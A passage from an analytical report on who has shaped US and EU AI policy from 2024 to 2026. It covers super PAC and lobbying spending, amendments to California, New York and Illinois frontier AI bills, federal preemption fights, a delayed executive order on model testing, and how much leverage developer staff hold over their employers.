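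| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so many of these candidates would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that by late October pro-industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so more of their money had gone to the party that went on to lose.

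In South Carolina, the money may have hurt Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Executives and companies seem to donate to campaigns more to gain access than to change results. Citation Needed, which publishes White's tracker, lists 20 candidates who received such donations in races that the AI super PACs stayed out of. Eleven of them won, all in races that forecasters already rated as likely or solid for their party. In North Carolina's Senate race, the donors gave $99,500 to the Democrat and $37,000 to the Republican.

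Staff donations to Bores and Wiener differed from donations made to gain access, because both men had already shown what they would do about AI. A donor seeking access can give to anyone likely to win, but one who wants a particular law needs one of the few candidates who will fight for it.

### Lobbying and campaign budgets

Lobbying continues between elections. The developers' reported spending on federal lobbying is much smaller than the super PACs' budgets, but it is growing quickly.

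| Organisation | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | Lobbying, July to September 2026 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | $7.5 million | Lobbying, July to September 2026 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $5.3 million | Lobbying, April to June 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Lobbying, April to June 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Lobbying, April to June 2026 |
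| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Over $140 million | Raised by April 2026 |
| Public First Action | $40 million | Gifts from Anthropic alone, 2026 |

Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The figures for April to June come from Issue One, which also counted 111 lobbyists working for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised almost four times as much in about eight months.

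Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The lobbying covered subjects such as export controls and AI safety standards, and a safety campaigner might welcome some of that spending.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable total for the safety nonprofits, but tax law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying. Meta spends more on lobbying in four days than a charity with a $2 million budget is allowed to spend in a year.

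Advocacy nonprofits have no such cap, and Public First Action has a lot of money. It is also the hardest group to classify as either developer or independent, because it is a nonprofit outside the companies but has received at least $40 million from Anthropic. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports two gifts of $20 million, the second in late July. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Such a condition has limited effect. If a nonprofit has $5 million for salaries and issue advertising, and a donor gives it another $5 million for those purposes, it can move its original $5 million to elections without breaking the condition.

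By Gage's figures, safety-minded and populist super PACs outspent their pro-industry rivals on candidates. Leading the Future raised far more than it visibly spent on federal races and ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Presumably much of the rest went to state races, its nonprofit and running costs. The public can't easily check, because the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

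### Staff money inside the nonprofits

Developers' staff can also fund nonprofits, and US tax law encourages them to give shares instead of cash. Suppose an early employee holds shares worth $1 million that cost almost nothing. If the employee sells them and pays federal capital gains tax at 20%, $800,000 is left to donate. If the employee instead gives the shares directly to a charity or an advocacy nonprofit, no capital gains tax is due and the organisation receives the full $1 million. Donations to a candidate's campaign don't get this treatment, so people whose wealth is mostly in shares have a tax incentive to give to nonprofits.

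Many employees have pledged to give away much of their wealth, and some of it already funds safety campaigning. This makes it hard to say which group has more influence. For example, employees might give a nonprofit $2 million, which its director uses to win over an undecided committee chair. A bill then passes that would have failed if either the money or the director had been missing. By the definition of policy influence, each caused the change, so it makes no sense to divide the credit between them.

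Any nonprofit has reason not to offend its donors, and these donors own part of the companies. A group that campaigns for a strict compute limit may be asking them to support a policy that would lower the value of their own shares. Some donors would accept that, and the OpenAI staff who gave to Bores were at least willing to oppose their company's president.

### Should the money go to a few organisations or many?

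These questions will matter more as OpenAI and Anthropic go public and their employees can sell their shares. In *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of AI safety, Anton Leicht argues that Washington's safety groups are not ready for the donations that will follow. Only a handful have experienced political staff, a reputation and a working super PAC, so new donors will give to the same few groups.

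He thinks those groups have already committed themselves to one strategy. They defend strong state laws while waiting for a better offer from Congress, and they have allied themselves with trade unions, child safety groups and populists who would reject many possible compromises. His example is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First and paid for advertisements against a federal AI bill that he thought deserved consideration. He doesn't call the strategy foolish, but he objects that nearly all the money supports it, and that a politician who cares about AI safety but dislikes the rest of the coalition has nowhere else to turn for support.

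Leicht also thinks concentrating money in one group is counterproductive. When one visible group spends $19 million on a candidate, opponents know whom to attack and can do so for much less. Other politicians see the fight and decide to say nothing about AI. He would prefer many unconnected organisations, including some that appeal to conservatives, defence hawks or supporters of the technology industry. He argues that donors should start now by promising money to groups that don't yet exist, because a new organisation needs time to hire trusted people and test its message.

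Leicht himself sets out a serious case for concentrating the money. The argument is that Democrats will probably lead any regulation of technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion, so a donor should join the coalition that exists. Some campaign operatives also justify the money spent defending Bores, arguing that Leading the Future would otherwise have gained the fearsome reputation it wanted. A single large fund can credibly promise to protect its allies in a way that ten small ones can't.

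He replies that money has two uses in politics. It can give politicians a reason to care about AI and a way of talking about it that suits their voters, which costs relatively little. It can also help get them elected, but even $19 million was not enough to win a primary for an appealing candidate. He would finish the first task in both parties before spending more on elections.

The Bores race supports Leicht less than he suggests, since Lasher was already the favourite and Bloomberg's money also helped him. Leicht's point about diminishing returns is stronger, because neither network gained much from the 2026 races it spent most on. But spreading the money across more groups would not diversify its sources. If 20 new groups all relied on Anthropic shareholders, a journalist could quickly find the connection, and an opponent could run the same advertisement against all of them.

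## Who has changed the text of AI laws and orders?

Legislators elected in November 2026 will vote on bills that other people have mostly written already. The history of AI bills since 2024 suggests that nonprofits draft bills and block the ones they dislike, executives can reach the president by phone, and staff make warnings believable. This division is rough, and several of the best-documented changes don't fit it.

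### California's vetoed bill

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Three nonprofits sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill, often helps to write it and then lobbies for it. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

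OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic sent Wiener a list of changes it wanted. In August Wiener removed a planned state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done any harm. Anthropic had asked for both changes, and Wiener said publicly that the amendments addressed its main concerns. Few changes to AI bills can be traced so clearly to their source, which in this case was a company's official letter rather than its staff.

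Staff joined in at the end, when more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September to sign the bill. Many were supporting a law that their own employer opposed, which should have made them unusually convincing. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California had also opposed the bill, so the veto can't be attributed to the companies alone.

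### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its other requirements for developers, including the duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement. Developers must publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical incidents. The law also protects some whistleblowers. Wiener added an audit clause in the summer of 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

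Nonprofits sponsored SB 53 too, but the bill also followed advice from a group of academics whom Newsom had asked for help after the veto. The group recommended greater transparency in June 2025. Anthropic has since hired one of its leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as chief global affairs officer, although that does not show why he gave the advice.

Part of SB 53 apparently came from Anthropic. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, wrote that Anthropic had supported the exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million and "in fact proposed an early version of it". He was answering the accusation that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt start-ups, so he had a reason to claim credit. Still, the claim is specific, and Wiener's office could easily have contradicted it.

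A federal draft released in June 2026 used SB 53's $500 million threshold, according to ArcaMax. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) found that the draft also copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word, and that the rules in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were substantially identical. People who shaped the copied clauses in California in 2025 therefore had some influence on the federal draft, even if they never met a member of Congress.

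New York's legislature had passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change it. In December she and the legislature agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and bring the text closer to California's. Alex Bores and his co-author kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Both sides got some of what they wanted, but the companies gained more.

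Illinois included the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its law requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but Bullock doubts that this will be enough, because developers choose and pay their auditors, who may compete to be the least troublesome. Illinois also gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. Bullock sees a similar weakness in California's disclosure rules, which xAI meets with a framework that gives little detail about how it reduces risk. Both examples show why influence over the less visible details of enforcement matters. Bullock's comparison of the laws does not show who persuaded Illinois to include audits.

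### Congress tries to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Some of the largest technology companies lobbied for the ban, and an unusually wide coalition fought it, including AI safety groups, child safety campaigners, unions, state attorneys general and Republican governors. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) warned that the ban could damage public trust in AI.

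Senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban, but the margin overstates the coalition's strength. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, had negotiated a weaker ban and then abandoned the compromise. Once it was clear that the ban would fail, even Ted Cruz, its leading advocate, voted to remove it. Anthropic also opposed the ban. Amodei said it would have blocked state action without replacing it with federal rules, although he preferred a single national standard in principle.

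Republican leaders tried again in November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation crediting a movement of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said only that both sides were "kind of dug in". Later that month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

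### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

The next proposal was the Great American AI Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. As a concession to the states' defenders, it would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to independent auditors licensed by a federal agency.

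Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban and, Bullock writes, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had motivated her to support it. If so, Anthropic helped start the federal negotiations by announcing a product.

Much of the dispute was about which laws the words "specifically regulating" would cover. If courts looked only at a state law's stated subject, the clause might remove little more than the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected them to look at the law's effect instead. His main precedent was *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to make.

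For example, a state might require companies that run chatbots to make them behave safely with children. But if a company could comply only by training the model differently, a court could treat the rule as regulating development and strike it down. Bullock was even more concerned that the clause would block future laws, since states would probably want stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI became more dangerous.

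Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) apparently started campaigning before the draft was out. MacKenzie, in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, writes that Trahan had announced work on a bill. The advertisements asked people in her district to call her office. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress against the clause. Two state senators, a Democrat and a Republican, led that letter in collaboration with ARI, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced another letter, sent two days later by more than 130 groups, including a large union.

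Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued publicly that the clause was far too broad. Its *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* includes a warning that technology companies would use the clause in court against state measures that its drafters never meant to override. The state legislators listed harms to children, workers, artists and consumers in a letter that ARI published. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

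Leicht thought the safety groups had dismissed a real opportunity. He complained that ARI's advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. In Leicht's account, the groups were holding out for a better deal and could not desert the allies who had helped them beat the 2025 ban. He considered both reasons defensible, but feared that politicians who tried something new would learn to expect an attack.

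### What the opponents got

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Four more members from both parties sponsored it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover. States could still regulate child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI.

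The consumer group Public Knowledge has the best-documented claim to have influenced this change. It opposed the June draft because its preemption was too broad, but offered to work with the sponsors, and it supported the July bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* says the sponsors took the group's criticism seriously and rewrote the bill, and that the change answered the group's central concern. This combination of a dated request, a matching change in the text and an acknowledgement from the drafter is rare in AI policy.

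Even so, the acknowledgement is imperfect evidence of influence, because Trahan had good reason to thank a group that had come round to her side and little reason to thank the one that had paid for advertisements against her. Her office's *What They're Saying* quotes praise from Encode, LawAI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and Leicht, but nothing from ARI. The public pressure may have made the private advice easier to accept. Encode did both, gathering petitions against the draft with ARI in June and welcoming the revision in July while still asking for further changes.

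There are other explanations for the narrower preemption clause. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that Trahan was already open to changes on 9 June, a week before the state legislators' letter. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that some industry groups also disliked the draft. The FRONTIER Act contained only part of the original 269-page draft, so a narrower clause made sense in any case.

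The Hugging Face hack probably explains less of the change. OpenAI admitted its role only two days before the bill appeared, after the sponsors had spent most of seven weeks revising it. The hack still helped them promote the bill. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited it in a statement that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published.

The July bill weakens Leicht's criticism, since the safety groups' resistance did not drive away the sponsors and the groups got a text they liked better. Leicht himself called the new bill "actually worth going for". But it did not become law, so nobody knows whether rejecting the June draft will lead to a better law.

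### Three bills in December and one from Anthropic

By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it a remarkable shift that none of the three preempts stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by the House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is the first of the three to deal directly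 with pacing.

Twenty organisations had asked the Senate on 16 September for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included Public Knowledge and all three sponsors of SB 1047. The SAFE AI Act includes much of what they asked for, whereas the FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards. This doesn't prove that the letter influenced either bill. Hacking incidents over the summer had also alarmed legislators, and Democrats, who had generally been more willing to defend state laws, had just won Congress.

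None of the sponsors names the outsiders who shaped the bills. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer asked for advice from "experts and safety leaders". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had learned about AI from experts, companies and researchers over four years, and that many of the companies' workers lived in his state. He did not say which of these people asked for the approval requirement.

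Dropping preemption seems to have lost some Republican support. Obernolte, who had wanted preemption most, has not formally joined the new FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, who wants Utah and other states to be free to set their own safeguards. A bill usually needs support from more than one member of the other party to pass a closely divided Congress.

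Anthropic had written its own bill, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators could certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The bill required the court to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of releasing it.

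The bill would also have overridden state frontier laws and prevented state legislatures or courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Encode's Nathan Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry". Hashim acknowledged that the bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on companies' security. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Public criticism made the company reconsider text it was giving legislators, which couldn't have happened if the draft had stayed private.

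### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026 the White House planned an executive order under which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Officials had negotiated the wording for weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they supported it. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, while executives he had invited to the ceremony were travelling to Washington.

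In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) describes calls to Trump from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March, had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan. He then told Trump that voluntary testing might become licensing in practice and slow new models, and that a later president could make the testing compulsory.

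Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, less than two weeks later. The biggest difference, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*, was that the testing period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The order also includes a statement that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, which addresses Sacks's objection, though the May text may have included it too. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the order the industry's "latest victory".

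The winners were only part of the industry, since two of the leading developers had been content with 90 days. The callers delayed the order and probably weakened it, but they did not stop it. Trump said he delayed it because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). He may have taken that argument from Sacks or already believed it. ARI still welcomed the signed order, because the administration had previously dismissed AI safety altogether.

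Outside groups had also tried to reach Trump that week. In a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, more than 60 of his supporters, including Steve Bannon, asked him to require powerful models to pass government tests before release. But Sacks had direct access to Trump shortly before the ceremony. No report describes any developer's staff taking part independently of their employer.

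### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's 2025 code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. Two vice-chairs worked for nonprofits: Markus Anderljung at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Daniel Privitera at the KIRA Center in Berlin. Both had an official role in drafting the code, although they served as experts and not as their employers' representatives.

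Companies, nonprofits, academics and governments could attend the online general meetings and comment on each draft. The chairs also held separate workshops with the large model developers, whose employees attended as lobbyists. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access.

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The final code, published in July 2025, requires developers to assess four specific risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological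 and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Companies had wanted fewer obligations, so their better access may explain the change. But AI safety organisations care most about the risks that stayed on the list, while many of the groups that lost were working on civil rights. The experts may also have thought a shorter list would be more practical. Records of who attended which meeting can't show which explanation is right. Despite the companies' better access, Meta refused to sign the final code.

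### Does the division of labour hold?

Nonprofits and companies both write bills. Anthropic may have had more effect through two changes to California bills than through a whole bill in Washington. Legislators find it easier to accept a small amendment from a company than a complete law. The best-documented request from a nonprofit came from Public Knowledge, a general consumer group, so crediting every nonprofit success to AI safety organisations would exaggerate their influence. Crediting Sacks's phone call to "the labs" likewise exaggerates the labs' influence.

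Nonprofits and companies have both blocked AI policy. Companies helped to defeat SB 1047 and weaken the RAISE Act, and Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg held up an executive order within a day. Nonprofits have been most successful at protecting state laws, where they had the support of governors and attorneys general. They have not yet got a strong federal law passed, which requires a majority to agree on a text as well as on objections to other proposals.

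Executives can reach the president, but he doesn't always do what they want. Anthropic's chief executive had met Trump, and its lobbyists had commented on the testing plan. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public.

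Staff have had the least visible effect on the text. The provision most closely linked to them is SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, which resembles a request that current and former employees made in a 2024 letter. But SB 1047 had included whistleblower protections before they wrote it, so nonprofits and legislators may have come up with the idea independently. Staff may have more influence as a source for others. The 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate in September cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in arguing for binding rules, and Schiff, whose state has many AI workers, says he has heard about the danger for years. This kind of influence could be considerable without ever appearing in a comparison of drafts.

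| Measure | Change | Who sought it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, amendments | No new state agency; fewer lawsuits before harm occurs | Anthropic | Strong: a written request, and Wiener acknowledged it |
| SB 1047, veto | Bill failed | OpenAI, Google, Meta, some members of Congress | Moderate: open opposition, but Newsom gave his own reasons |
| SB 53 | Exemption from the main duties below $500 million in revenue | Anthropic | Moderate: Amodei's own account |
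| RAISE Act | Smaller fines; no ban on releasing dangerous models | Industry groups | Moderate: they lobbied Hochul, who also wanted to match California |
| SB 315 | Independent audits | Unclear | Weak |
| 2025 ban on state AI laws | Senate removed it | Nonprofits, state officials, unions, Anthropic | Strong for the coalition, weak for any one member |
| Trahan-Obernolte draft, July revision | Narrower preemption | Public Knowledge, ARI, Encode and others | Strong for Public Knowledge, moderate for the rest |
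| Three bills of December 2026 | No preemption of stronger state laws | 20 organisations | Weak to moderate: the hacks and the election are rival causes |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Testing period cut from 90 days to 30 | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg | Moderate: reported calls, then a change in the direction they wanted |
| EU code of practice | Discrimination no longer on the compulsory list | Unclear; companies wanted fewer duties | Weak: unequal access, but no traced request |

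## How much power do staff have over their own employers?

Company lobbyists have changed the wording of several AI laws, so staff could influence policy by changing what those lobbyists ask for. Staff have some leverage because a developer would struggle to replace its best researchers. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by an investor in AI companies, relays one expert's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but so has the competition for the best of them. The essay put standout researchers' pay at $5 million a year or more, and Curi reports that in 2025 a few received packages worth hundreds of millions.

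In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either complain or leave. Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could easily leave. Even if a researcher never threatens to resign, a chief executive who knows that a rival would readily hire that researcher has a reason to listen, and may support a bill or turn down a contract to keep them. Executives still control the budget. The Brookings essay concedes that probably no single employee could stop a release, and that when people resign in protest, others take their jobs, often with similar ideas.

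Unlike staff, nonprofits can't threaten to resign, so they have to put pressure on developers through publicity, customers, investors or the courts. According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), the boycott campaign QuitGPT said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year, about what a developer might offer one of the most sought-after researchers. Most users pay nothing, so the real loss was probably far smaller.

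Outsiders have had more success through state officials. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to free its business from its nonprofit parent's control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whom nonprofits and former employees had petitioned. Outsiders also quote staff to make their own warnings more credible. To recruit people for a walkout on 20 October 2026, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quoted an AI developer's employee as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

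### What staff have won and lost

| Date | Company | What staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Thousands signed a petition against a military contract and several resigned | Google gave up the contract |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Over 730 threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned | Altman returned |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | About 200 asked it to drop military contracts | No known change |
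| February to April 2026 | Google | Petitions and a court brief against unrestricted military use | Google signed the deal |
| Up to September 2026 | OpenAI | Criticised the political donations of its president | He dropped a planned $25 million gift |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | A researcher resigned and colleagues publicly agreed with the warning | No known change |

The 2018 contract was for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. After the protest, Google also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, and it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and the staff kept Google out of this work for less than seven years, until it removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

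By then DeepMind's staff had already tried again, with a letter in 2024. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* puts its 200 signatories at about 5% of the workforce. That is a larger share than signed the July 2026 statement at OpenAI, but DeepMind's management could apparently ignore the letter.

OpenAI's staff did better in 2026 against their president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future and had given half of it. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that he would not give the rest. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff, based on internal messages. There had also been a public backlash, so they may not deserve all the credit. The decision probably changed few elections, because Leading the Future did not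 spend all the money it already had.

Employees also told Curi that they had helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation and work with state legislators. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributed its positions to how quickly its technology was advancing. Other people close to the companies said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three explanations could be true, but only the first would count as staff influence.

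If the staff did change OpenAI's position, they may also have made it a less effective lobbyist. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which no longer led on policy, though a White House official praised the company as a partner. Policymakers complained that companies opposed a proposal one month and supported it the next. Such inconsistency from an opponent may help safety campaigners nearly as much as an ally's support would.

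OpenAI's tolerance soon reached its limit. The day after the report about Brockman, it said it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling confidential information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon deal

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the most detailed account of an attempt to restrain a developer from inside. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused such terms because it would not allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

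Turner reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care a great deal about losing ten people it could not replace, or even one. Turner was thinking of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop the deal. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to two policy managers, who never gave Turner an assessment.

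Turner thinks a large group would have been easier to break up. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer some of them $15 million each to stay. Once a few accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving could achieve anything.

Dean and 18 DeepMind employees signed a court brief that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had organised in support of Anthropic. The *New York Times* then reported that the signatures, along with memories of 2018, had made some Pentagon officials wary of relying on Google. With a nonprofit's help, staff had briefly affected the government's view of their employer. In late April more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive to refuse classified work, but Google signed a contract for it anyway. The contract says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight,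 but Google has no right to veto a lawful use.

Turner resigned over the deal and knew of only one other person who did. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to quit, because the contract would otherwise contain at least one binding limit. But Dean may have threatened to quit and still failed to get one. Hassabis has argued that people who stay involved can help decide safety questions when they arise. Turner replies that nobody who stayed involved got a binding concession. Turner's essay also contains some evidence for Hassabis's view. In February, Google had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon drone contest after an internal ethics review.

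Google had more to lose by refusing in 2026 than in 2018. The government had just punished Anthropic, and several rivals had accepted similar terms. Layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had also reduced staff's bargaining power, according to current and former employees cited in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

Some DeepMind staff in London responded by trying to unionise, which would let ordinary engineers bargain without the backing of someone as senior as Jeff Dean. They want an independent ethics body, a restored ban on weapons work and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. In May the Communication Workers Union said 98% of its members who voted at DeepMind had backed the bid, though the wider staff had not voted. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two unions asked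 a government arbitration body on 12 November to order a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company has also let a third union recruit in its British offices, but only after a change in the law.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that, as of 1 December, organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 people. Winning it might not get them what they want, because DeepMind argues that it would have to bargain only about matters such as hours and holiday pay, not about which contracts staff work on. A union could still organise people to stop work, and the campaign's plans include "research strikes" in which staff would not work on products such as Gemini.

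### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that OpenAI staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

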